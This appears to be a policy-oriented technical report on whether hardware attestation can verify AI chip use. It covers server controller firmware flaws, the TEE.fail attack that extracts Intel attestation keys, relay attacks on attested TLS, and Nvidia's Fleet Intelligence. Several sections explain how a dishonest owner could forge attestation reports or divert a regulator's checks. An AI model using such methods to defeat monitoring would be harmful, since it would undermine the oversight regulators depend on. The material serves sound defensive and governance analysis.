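An attacker needed administrator access to the controller to use any of these methods. As of January 2026, CVE Program's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record of one of the flaws, listed no known exploitation. The need for administrator access protects an ordinary company against outsiders, but a regulator cannot count on it, because an owner who wants to defeat a monitor already has that access. The AMI flaw, by contrast, gives outsiders a way to take over the controller but would be of little use to owners, who already have the password.

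### Why the flaws last

Controller flaws spread widely because many brands share suppliers. A mistake at AMI can reach more than a dozen manufacturers and, through them, many cloud companies. Data centres also tend to buy many identical machines, so a single flaw may affect thousands of servers. Eclypsium points out that a company's backup site in another region may have the same flaw.

A breach at one supplier can also expose another's source code. After a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, AMI's code appeared on the internet, and Eclypsium used it to find two serious flaws, which it disclosed in 2023. Eclypsium wrote working attacks within hours and saw no reason why criminals or governments could not do the same.

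Open-source firmware can also be vulnerable. Nvidia bases its controller firmware on OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to firmware like AMI's. In September 2026 the security company runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, including one that let attackers bypass authentication, according to *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). Servers share other firmware that can have flaws too. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports one in the software that starts the main processor.

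Patches reach servers slowly. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), but most owners could not install it directly. Each server maker first had to build the fix into its own firmware, and owners then had to take machines out of service to update them. New servers also often arrive with old firmware. Patches can also fail, as Supermicro's did. The AMI flaw closely resembled one that AMI had patched in 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the earlier fix was incomplete or a later change had reintroduced the flaw.

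Some owners leave known weaknesses unfixed for much longer. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet with a 13-year-old flaw. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, runZero reported 86,000 controllers on the internet in August 2026 and announced more than a dozen new flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Neither count shows how many of the controllers are in servers with AI chips, and a well-run AI data centre would not normally leave its controllers open to the internet.

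Few owners would notice an infected controller. Antivirus programs run on the server's main operating system and cannot inspect the controller. Eclypsium says that administrators may mistake malicious firmware for broken hardware, and that removing the firmware can require special tools or soldering. In 2019 the company showed that malicious firmware on a rented cloud server could remain after one customer left and affect the next.

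An infected controller can also weaken the server's other protections. NSA (2023) warned that attackers could use a controller to disable secure boot and the trusted platform module, which check and record what the main system runs. Disabling them would not alone let attackers forge a report from an H100, because the accelerator signs its reports with its own key, but attackers could still cut its power.

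### What the defences would have stopped

The usual first defence is to put controllers on a separate network that only administrators can reach. This would have stopped anyone from using the AMI flaw directly from the internet, but not an intruder already on the management network, which is why Eclypsium's score falls only from 10.0 to 9.4 when the controller is off the internet. Malware on the server could also attack the controller through their internal connection, and Amnpardaz said that iLOBleed could do this even with the controller's network cable unplugged. Isolation does not protect against the owner, who runs the network. A governance monitor also could not be completely isolated, because it needs to send its reports outside.

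Signature checks would not have blocked the AMI attack, because the vulnerable code was AMI's own and would have had a valid signature. A sound check would have made it harder for the intruder to install lasting malware afterwards. It would also have stopped the altered Supermicro updates, which got through because Supermicro's check failed. Old firmware versions also have valid signatures, so preventing downgrades requires rollback protection, in which the device stores a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses anything older.

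The best defence against iLOBleed would have been an independent root of trust, a separate component that measures the controller's firmware before it starts and reports the result by a route the controller cannot alter. The malware could still have displayed a false version number, but the measurement would not have matched the approved value. To catch Binarly's altered firmware, the component would have had to check every stage of start-up. It would also need to be out of the controller's reach, given the NSA's warning about disabled security chips. Some engineers favour open designs for such components so that outsiders can inspect them.

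A root of trust would not have prevented exploitation of the AMI flaw, because the attack worked on unaltered firmware. A verifier could have used it to identify controllers still running the vulnerable version, but would then have had to decide whether to accept their reports. Rejecting them as soon as AMI released its fix would have penalised honest owners still waiting for a patch from HPE or Lenovo, while continuing to accept them would have meant relying on controllers that an intruder could already have taken over.

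## TEE.fail: forged attestation from trusted processors

An independent root of trust could have exposed malware like iLOBleed by signing a true measurement of the controller's firmware, but only if its signing key stayed secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack they called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access take such a key from a recent server processor. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News. They used a key from one fully patched Intel machine to sign false statements that Intel's verification system accepted at its highest level of trust.

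### The question and the results

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues asked how much a physical attack on a modern TEE costs and whether a hobbyist could afford one. Makers of TEEs say their products do not fully protect against attackers with physical access. Yet some blockchain networks let anyone anywhere join with a computer that passes attestation, so they rely on the hardware to keep secrets from its owner. Supporters of these networks had argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive instruments. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

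The researchers tested servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5, the current type of server memory. These processors offer three TEEs. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. All three encrypt data before it leaves the processor for memory. The researchers observed the encrypted data on its way to memory and deduced secrets from it without breaking the cipher.

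The researchers recovered the key on which all the Intel machine's attestations depend by observing a single signing operation. SGX and TDX share this key, so stealing it defeated both. The machine had the status "UpToDate", which Intel's system gives to processors with all current security fixes.

AMD's newest server processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the cloud company's software from reading even the encrypted form of a customer's memory. It does not hide the traffic between the processor and the memory modules. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. Those keys were not part of AMD's attestation system. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD products, but Chuang and colleagues describe that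 result only for Intel. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, gives a likely reason: Intel's TEEs hold their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

The team also attacked software that people use. They extracted a private key from a node of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, and used it to get the master key protecting the whole network's data. They did this without touching Intel's attestation software, so protecting that software alone would not have stopped them. They also showed how a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could learn its secrets and trade ahead of its users. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy, that the attacks did not apply to the live system, and that they fell within its existing threat model.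 The two sides disagree mainly about whether an operator of the live system could do what the researchers did.

The price covers only the parts, and the attack also takes expertise. Several members of the team had already broken SGX on older machines. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A data centre's owner could meet both conditions, because it already controls the operating system and can hire experts. The press report gives the duration of the attack as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15.

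### How comparison defeats the encryption

The attack worked because the processors encrypt memory deterministically: the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, or encrypted form, until the key changes. Suppose that a memory location can hold only four values, and that the processor encrypts them like this:

| Value | Ciphertext at address A | Ciphertext at address B |
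|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9C | 41 |
| 1 | 3F | E7 |
| 2 | B2 | 08 |
| 3 | 57 | DA |

An observer without the key sees only the ciphertexts. If B2 appears twice at address A, the observer learns that the program stored the same value there both times, but not what the value was. Suppose the program is public and always begins by storing 0, 1, 2 and 3 at address A in that order. The observer sees 9C, 3F, B2 and 57, and learns which ciphertext stands for each value at that address. If the program later stores a secret there and the observer sees 57, 9C, 57, the secret must be 3, 0, 3.

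In symbols, the processor computes

*c* = E<sub>K</sub>(*a*, *v*)

where *v* is the value, *a* the address, *K* the secret key and *c* the ciphertext. Because the address is one of the inputs, the list for address A is useless at address B. A stronger scheme adds a number *n* that changes with every write:

*c* = E<sub>K</sub>(*a*, *n*, *v*)

With the second scheme, storing 2 at address A might produce B2 the first time and 6E the next, so the observer could no longer match the two outputs.

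Real processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, which gives 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, too many to list. The attack therefore works only where a program stores one of a few predictable values. Intel's signing software stored such values. It used the digits of a secret number to choose entries from a small table it had prepared, so an observer who recognised the entries could work out the digits. Intel's type of signature requires a new secret number each time, and anyone who learns the number for one signature can calculate the permanent key.

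Intel (2026) describes the encryption as a codebook and suggests that programmers mix random data into sensitive values. Mixing it in once only makes the codebook larger. Changing the random data on every write protects better but takes more memory, and programmers would have to do this work themselves for each program.

### Speed and memory size

Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, used the stronger scheme. It varied the encryption on every write and kept a tree of counters for the protected memory, with the top level inside the processor, where an attacker could not change it. The processor could therefore detect when someone altered the stored data (an integrity attack) or put back an old copy (a replay attack).

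To check protected memory, the processor had to fetch several levels of the tree, which slowed programs that used much of that memory (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, first published by Intel in 2021). The tree also took up memory that the server's owner had paid for. Each additional level let SGX protect eight times as much memory, but the processor then had to fetch and store that level too.

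The survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the protected memory limit at 128 MB for the PC version and 512 GB for the server version that Intel released in 2021. That is a 4,096-fold increase, or 8<sup>4</sup>, so the old design would have needed four more levels. Chuang and colleagues give the increase as 512 MB to 1 TB, which is about half as large but would also have required four more levels. A large AI model is far too big for the old protected area.

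Intel therefore removed the tree. Without it, encryption adds only a small delay to each access to protected memory. Johnson and colleagues added other safeguards to keep hostile software out, including a mark on each piece of memory that shows whether protected software wrote it. Their own comparison shows that the server version is weaker against physical attacks. It does not protect against an attacker who alters or replays data, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, not if they watch it as the data changes. TEE.fail exploits this last limitation, which Intel had published four years earlier.

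AMD made a similar choice and warns in its guidance for programmers that the same data at the same location will always encrypt to the same ciphertext.

### What a stolen key can sign

Intel's attestation uses two keys. Intel certifies the first, which is unique to the machine. The machine uses it to certify a second key, then uses the second key to sign the reports sent to verifiers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the first key, so they could certify their own second key and sign forged reports on any computer, including one without a TEE. The Ritual essay describes one of their forged reports, which contained nonsensical measurements but still verified as UpToDate.

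A careful verifier would have rejected that report because its measurements did not match the approved list, but a forger can copy the approved values. Requiring a fresh random number in each report does not help, because the forger can include the number and sign it immediately. The verifier has nothing else to check. If a treaty required a protected program to count the operations in every training run, a company with a stolen key could train its model outside that program and sign any total it chose.

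The damage is limited because Intel's certificate contains an identifier unique to the processor. A regulator with a registry of machines would notice duplicates, so an owner who wanted false reports from 500 servers would have to extract 500 keys. At 15 minutes each, that would take 125 hours, plus the time to prepare each machine. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale is much weaker against an attack that a small team could repeat on hundreds of servers within a few weeks.

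In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod pointed out that someone could also extract a key from a processor, sell the processor second-hand, and use the key months or years later. They could then forge the machine's reports even if its new owner is honest.

An attacker could also obtain the secret from Intel instead of extracting it from the machine. In Intel's paper, Johnson and colleagues state that the company keeps a copy of the root secret from which a processor's certified key derives. In servers with several processors, Intel's registration service receives an equivalent secret. The Ritual essay suggests that the US government could order a chipmaker to hand over such keys, though its author calls this speculative and gives no example. A foreign government that already suspects Washington's influence over chipmakers would have to consider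 that Washington might be able to forge an American data centre's reports without opening a server.

### Why Nvidia's attestation was affected

Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's confidential computing by attacking the main processor it depends on, without extracting a key from an Nvidia accelerator. In a confidential cloud service, the customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That software checks the accelerator's attestation, sets up an encrypted connection to the accelerator and sends it work.

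A remote verifier therefore needs two signed statements. The accelerator's statement shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running in confidential mode. The main processor's statement shows that the virtual machine is running approved software, which the verifier relies on to use the right accelerator and keep its connection secure. Once the researchers could forge the main processor's statement, they could replace the virtual machine with any software they liked. They obtained a genuine attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer and presented it as their own, a form of relay attack.

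The researchers tested this on dstack, Phala Network's tool for running programs in TDX. Two applications, a programming notebook and an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers described the protected virtual machine as the "trust anchor" of Nvidia's system.

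TEE.fail affects some proposals for governing AI chips much more than others. A location check in which the accelerator signs each reply with its own key does not depend on the main processor's attestation, so TEE.fail gives no direct way to forge it. The attack would also be hard to repeat on an H100, whose memory sits inside the chip's package instead of on separate modules. Workload attestation is more exposed, because a verifier confirming what software and data went into a training run has to trust the main processor that supplied them. In an AI server, that processor is typically made by Intel or AMD.

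### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers had published two related attacks a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, the previous type of memory.

| Attack | Method | Memory | Main result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive: observes encrypted data | DDR4 | Took an SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Active: redirects access to memory | DDR4 | Read and changed data protected by SGX; also affected AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
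| TEE.fail | Passive: observes encrypted data | DDR5 | Took the key behind SGX and TDX attestation; took programs' keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |

Many of the same researchers developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and both attacks use the same principle. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap researchers extracted the attestation key from an SGX server. According to the Ritual essay, this took less than 45 minutes, and the researchers used a forged report to join a test version of the Secret network, which then sent them the secret from which it derives its keys. They recommended that such networks stop accepting unknown parties as trusted members.

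Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, made two memory addresses refer to the same physical location. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write data inside SGX. The Leuven group had published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes that looked for duplicate addresses when the server started. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes in a review of earlier attacks that Battering RAM evaded that check. KU Leuven put the cost of the equipment at less than 50 euros.

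Some of Intel's newer processors have an integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each piece of memory and raises an alarm if the data no longer matches. Intel recommends it against active attacks like Battering RAM. It makes servers somewhat less reliable because it uses some of the space they reserve for correcting memory errors, and it cannot detect old data that someone has put back with its old check value. It does not stop passive attacks like WireTap or TEE.fail, because the attacker only observes the data and changes nothing that the processor could check.

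### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind were not their responsibility. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but does not change Intel's position on physical attacks. Intel had declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It had given the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

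AMD's reply refers readers to its original description of SEV-SNP, which excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine because they were "very complex" and required significant access and resources (AMD, 2020). The new attacks make that reasoning outdated, though they still require access. The exclusion also doesn't fully cover TEE.fail, because AMD described attackers who interfere with memory and the researchers only observed it. Intel's 2021 paper described the risk from someone who watches data change more precisely.

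Schneier rejects the defence because, he argues, physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to withstand. He describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If the company that runs the chip can defeat the protection for $1,000, the separation depends on that company's good behaviour.

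The makers can fairly answer that they published the limitation, but their explanations of what TEEs are for have encouraged customers to expect more. Johnson and colleagues write that cloud companies would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", yet in the same paper they give up protection against physical replay. For an ordinary cloud customer, the exclusion is still a reasonable tradeoff. A large cloud company has a reputation to lose, and it has guards, biometric locks and cameras. An outsider or a rogue employee would have to get past those controls, attach equipment to a running server and leave unnoticed.

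This trade-off fails when the chip's owner is the one being monitored, because the guards then work for the attacker. An AI server costs hundreds of times as much as the equipment for TEE.fail, so even the commercial firms in Ansari's lowest tier of attackers could afford to attack the hardware. Ansari expected these firms to look mainly for mistakes in software.

A regulator should therefore treat an attestation from a main processor in the owner's possession as the owner's claim, which is inconvenient but not very expensive to falsify. Attestation remains more useful where the regulator trusts the data centre but not its customers. A foreign company could use TEE.fail to misreport a training run on servers it had bought, but not on accelerators it rented from a large American cloud, because it could not reach the memory modules.

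### Fixes and further attacks in 2026

No software update can fix the processors now in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. The researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and call for research on non-deterministic encryption that can protect large memories. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

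Most of the effort has instead gone into proving who has the machine. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks the machine's attestation as before, then checks that a company it trusts has endorsed the same machine. A report forged with a key taken from a server in a basement will carry the identity of a machine that no trusted company has endorsed. Intel has also begun to release the tools. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, company moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version, which extracts the identities of machines for their owners to sign.

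Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, works in much the same way but covers processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation issues certificates for the unique identifiers of its processors and can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects theft. In his tests, checking a certificate added about five milliseconds to attestation. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and sometimes sends members to see the machines in person. This is slower and more expensive, but it does not rely on a single company's word.

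These schemes would have stopped the researchers from passing off a machine in their laboratory as one in a guarded data centre, but they do little about a dishonest owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the endorsed organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a training run already knows who owns the servers, so a certificate from that company gives the regulator no more confidence in the reports. Visits by outsiders are more useful because they can confirm that a processor is where the register places it, but they cannot rule out an attack after the visitors leave.

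Resetting a machine may help an honest buyer. According to the Ritual essay, a factory reset of SGX gives the machine a new identity, so forged reports under the old identity would no longer match a current endorsement. Elod had asked on Intel's forum whether owners could combine a procedure like this with a physical audit and then lock the machine away, but got no reply there. An inspector could try the same approach by watching the reset and then sealing the server, which would remove the danger from keys stolen earlier. To prevent new theft, the seal would have to keep the owner away from the memory for years, or at least show reliably that someone had broken it. The physical fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would avoid stored keys.

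Another group has extracted the root seed from which AMD's processors derive their attestation keys, without any physical attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how they did this using software alone on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor. They first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, which let them run their own code on its internal security processor. They then used weak access controls to read the seed from the chip's fuses.

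The result fills a gap in TEE.fail, where Chuang and colleagues took only programs' keys on AMD. The makers' usual defence doesn't apply either, because nobody had to touch the hardware. New firmware might block the method on machines that nobody has attacked yet, but it could not make a copied seed secret again, because the seed is permanent. A verifier that still accepted Milan processors would have to decide which of them had stayed in trustworthy hands since leaving the factory.

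## Attested TLS: a genuine report from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the report is genuine but comes from another machine, so the attacker needs no stolen attestation key. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of the Dresden University of Technology and two colleagues reported that relay attacks threaten attested TLS, a method for connecting securely to a TEE over the internet.

### What attested TLS is for

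Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange public values and use them to compute a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The server then signs the exchange, and a certificate links its signing key to a name, such as a bank's web address. This identifies who runs the server but not what software is running on it.

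Attestation identifies the software but does not create a private connection. A client with confidential data wants both. Meta's Private Processing, for example, handles WhatsApp users' AI requests inside TEEs, and users need to know that their messages are going only to one of those protected machines.

Attested TLS combines the two. In the designs that Sardar's team studied, the server sends its attestation during the handshake. To tie the attestation to the connection, the server's software uses a small field in the report that it can fill with any value *d*:

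*report* = Sign<sub>AK</sub>(*measurements*, *d*)

AK is the chip's attestation key. The chip signs *d* without interpreting it, so the strength of the tie depends on what the designers put in *d*.

### Three machines

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a protected machine in a cloud data centre, but an intruder controls an unprotected machine on the route between them. The hospital connects and sends a random number for the report to include. The intruder's machine forwards the number to the protected machine, which puts it in the field *d* of a report, signs the report and sends it back. The intruder's machine then forwards the report to the hospital.

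| What the hospital wants to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did a genuine chip sign the report? | Yes |
| Do the measurements match the approved software? | Yes |
| Does the report contain the new random number? | Yes |
| Did the machine at the other end of the connection sign it? | No, but the hospital cannot tell |

Every signature is valid, but the hospital draws a false conclusion and encrypts the records with a secret it shares with the intruder's machine.

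In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno described the same problem for trusted platform modules and called it the cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer forwards the user's request for an attestation to a security chip in another computer, which the attacker controls. That chip correctly reports that its own computer is running clean software, so the user believes the infected computer is clean. The user in Parno's scenario can at least see and touch the computer being checked, but a regulator checking chips abroad usually cannot.

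### Seven ways to tie the report to the connection

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven choices for the field *d*. None of the seven prevented a relay in all the conditions they considered. ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted the paper.

| Contents of the field *d* | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's Private Processing, original design |
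| Separate random number for the attestation | None named |
| Value computed from the client's greeting | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Separate random number and value from the greeting | None named |
| Separate random number and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design |
| All three of the above: random number, greeting value and public key | A draft internet standard |

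If the field contains only values that the client sent, an intruder can pass them on, as in the hospital example. Including the server's public key makes this harder, because the intruder's machine then needs the matching private key to complete the handshake, so a relay works only if that key has leaked.

Press coverage tended to omit this condition. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven methods prevented relays, without mentioning that some of the attacks need a stolen key. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding on behalf of Cocos AI but maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. They concede that the attestation adds no protection once the key has left the TEE.

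Sakurai argues that in the stronger designs, leaking the key would require a physical attack, but he assumes that the TEE otherwise works as intended. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) do not make that assumption. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, they point out that ordinary software inside the protected machine usually generates the key, so a fault there could make the key predictable. They cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. They do not claim that anyone has used this flaw against attested TLS.

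At a standards meeting in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea, an engineer at Arm, asked why the analysis focused on this one key leaking when an attacker might obtain a different one. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems offered ordinary TLS as a counterexample to the idea that a leaked key ruins everything. An eavesdropper who later steals a server's signing key still cannot decrypt recorded traffic, because each connection has its own temporary secret. Attested TLS could aim for similar resilience. That would be valuable where the owner is the attacker, since TEE.fail showed that such an owner can extract signing keys from protected programs.

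### The affected products

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI, a system for running joint computations on confidential data. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on Intel and AMD processors. No patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026. The record states that an attacker must first extract the connection's private key.

Other developers responded separately. In July, Edgeless Systems published a warning about relay attacks on Contrast, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype. In September, a company called Privasys moved the attestation in two of its products to after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

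They also compare the severity score of the Cocos AI flaw, 7.5 out of 10, with the lower scores of several attacks on TEE hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading for TEE.fail, which has no score because chipmakers do not count physical attacks. An attack like TEE.fail is one way to steal the key that a relay attack on Cocos AI requires.

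### How formal analysis finds such errors

Trail of Bits, a respected security company, audited Meta's system in 2025 and did not notice the relay attack. According to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), the company's reviewers did not use formal methods, which analyse a protocol mathematically.

Sardar's team used a program called ProVerif. The researchers write down what each party sends and checks, and state a property that should always hold. ProVerif then searches for a sequence of messages that would break the property, given an attacker who controls the network and can read, block, alter or invent any message, but cannot decrypt anything without the key. The search includes exchanges that a third machine joins, which people reviewing a design may miss because they tend to follow the exchange its designers intended.

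The property here concerns the secret behind each connection. For any report *e* and any secrets *x* and *y*:

client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and server issues *e* on a connection with secret *y* ⇒ *x* = *y*

The property fails in the hospital example because the hospital shares the connection secret *x* with the intruder's machine, while the protected machine shares a different secret, *y*, with the intruder's machine. If the protected machine had put a value derived from *y* in the field *d*, the hospital could have compared it with one derived from *x* and rejected the report.

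TLS derives several keys from the initial secret, including one for the later part of the handshake and another for the data that follows. Tying the attestation to the data key would be strongest, and would guarantee the weaker ties as well. In March 2026 Sardar reported that none of the seven methods achieved even the weakest tie, to the initial secret. The team's proposed repair ties the attestation to the handshake key. It cannot use the data key during the handshake, because that key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the attestation, which would then have to contain a value computed from itself.

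A proof covers only the properties the researchers thought to state. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar praised attestation during the handshake for "offering high security via formal verification". His team later used a new model to find an attack that its earlier analysis could not detect. Someone at the March meeting asked how anyone could be certain the new model was correct, and Sardar answered that conference reviewers would examine it.

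The hardware in a model is also assumed to be sound except where the researchers specify a failure. Sardar's team specified a leaked connection key. ProVerif could not have discovered TEE.fail, because it has no information about how a processor encrypts its memory. A proof about a design also doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026 that its software could accept reports from AMD machines even when the reports' *d* field was empty, which makes the choice among the seven methods irrelevant.

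### The search for a repair

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on attested TLS called SEAT. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, commits it to formal analysis while it drafts a standard. The charter also forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or to how TLS derives keys. The repair that Sardar's team proposed modifies one of those messages, so this rule is an obstacle to it.

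One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026. Its successor, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), ties the report to the opening messages from both sides and to the server's public key. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this prevents relays because neither side can determine the combined value alone, but they acknowledge that the design still needs formal validation. Sardar and colleagues reject the argument because the value contains no secret that only the two ends share.

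Sardar prefers to complete the handshake first and attest afterwards, using a value that both ends derive from the finished connection. He co-authored a competing draft, so he has a stake in the outcome. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) lists Google and Microsoft among the companies that already attest in this order. The weakness of attesting afterwards is that an application might start sending confidential data before the attestation has succeeded. Paul Wouters raised this objection at an earlier meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, *SEAT*). *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, without changes to the application.

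### Why a repair would not be enough for a regulator

The hospital does not much care which protected machine receives its records, as long as nobody else can read them, but a regulator usually wants to know about a particular machine. Suppose a company has declared 500 servers and promised to run only approved software on them. It keeps the promise on one server, trains a forbidden model on the other 499, and directs every connection from the regulator to the compliant one. Even a perfectly repaired version of attested TLS would not detect this, because each connection does end at the machine that signed the report.

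This is a diversion attack, in which the client's connection ends at a genuine protected machine other than the intended one. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested TLS connections could be diverted to any server in the world running the same software in a TEE. The designs they studied used attestation in place of the usual certificate, so the client never checked the server's identity. Sheffer and colleagues therefore recommend using attestation and a certificate together. But an ordinary certificate names the organisation that runs the server, so it would not show the regulator which of the company's 500 machines it had reached.

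A registry of chip identifiers would expose the fraud, since the same identifier would appear 500 times. But someone has to compile that registry, and participants in the SEAT group have asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

Checking more often doesn't solve the problem either. An attestation describes a machine only at the moment of signing, so a regulator might ask for a new one every hour. According to the March minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Jonathan Hoyland had analysed how Sardar's preferred design handles repeated attestations and found no guarantee that two reports on one connection came from the same device. Sardar expected measurements of the running software to supply that guarantee, but his model treated those measurements as constants, so it had not tested whether they would.

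A registered chip can also respond from the wrong country, and the added delay would not normally reveal it. In Rudy's preliminary tests, connecting and producing a report took about 140 milliseconds on an AMD server and 1,020 on an Intel one, while a detour to a machine 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds. Location checks therefore have to time a much faster response.

Even a report from the right chip in the right building does not identify who is using the chip. If the owner rents it to a university one week and to a sanctioned military laboratory the next, and both run the same approved software, the attestations will give the regulator no reason to suspect that the customer has changed.

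## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which Nvidia chips a company has and their condition. Eight days later, negotiators in Congress published a defence bill containing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to have some way to detect diverted chips. Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate because it already covers more than 100,000 chips. But it runs on the customer's server, so a dishonest customer would control the machine that sends the reports.

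### A maintenance tool

Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the accelerators' temperature, power use and errors, how busy they are, and the state of the links between them. It sends these readings to a service in Nvidia's cloud, which displays the whole fleet on a dashboard and warns of failing parts. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

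The service also carries out attestation, as Nvidia explained in a technical introduction in May 2026. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects a signed report from each accelerator and sends it to Nvidia's remote service for checking. This works only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, are monitored but not attested. If the owner of a Hopper chip sold it abroad and altered the agent to keep reporting it, the lack of a signed report wouldn't alert Nvidia, because Nvidia doesn't receive one for any Hopper chip.

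Even on a Blackwell chip, the signature covers the chip's identity and firmware but not its location. Nvidia's introduction describes "compute zones", groups of servers that a customer has enrolled at the same site, but doesn't mention measuring where the site is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. The service's reports therefore combine signed identity and firmware data with much weaker evidence of location.

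| Information | Where it comes from | What an owner would need to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip | The chip's signature | A stolen attestation key, or a relay from a genuine chip |
| Identity of an older chip | The agent | An altered agent |
| Power, temperature and use | The agent | An altered agent |
| Compute zone | The customer | A false entry |
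| Distance, if the service times replies | The delay before a reply | Something near the timing server that can answer for the chip |

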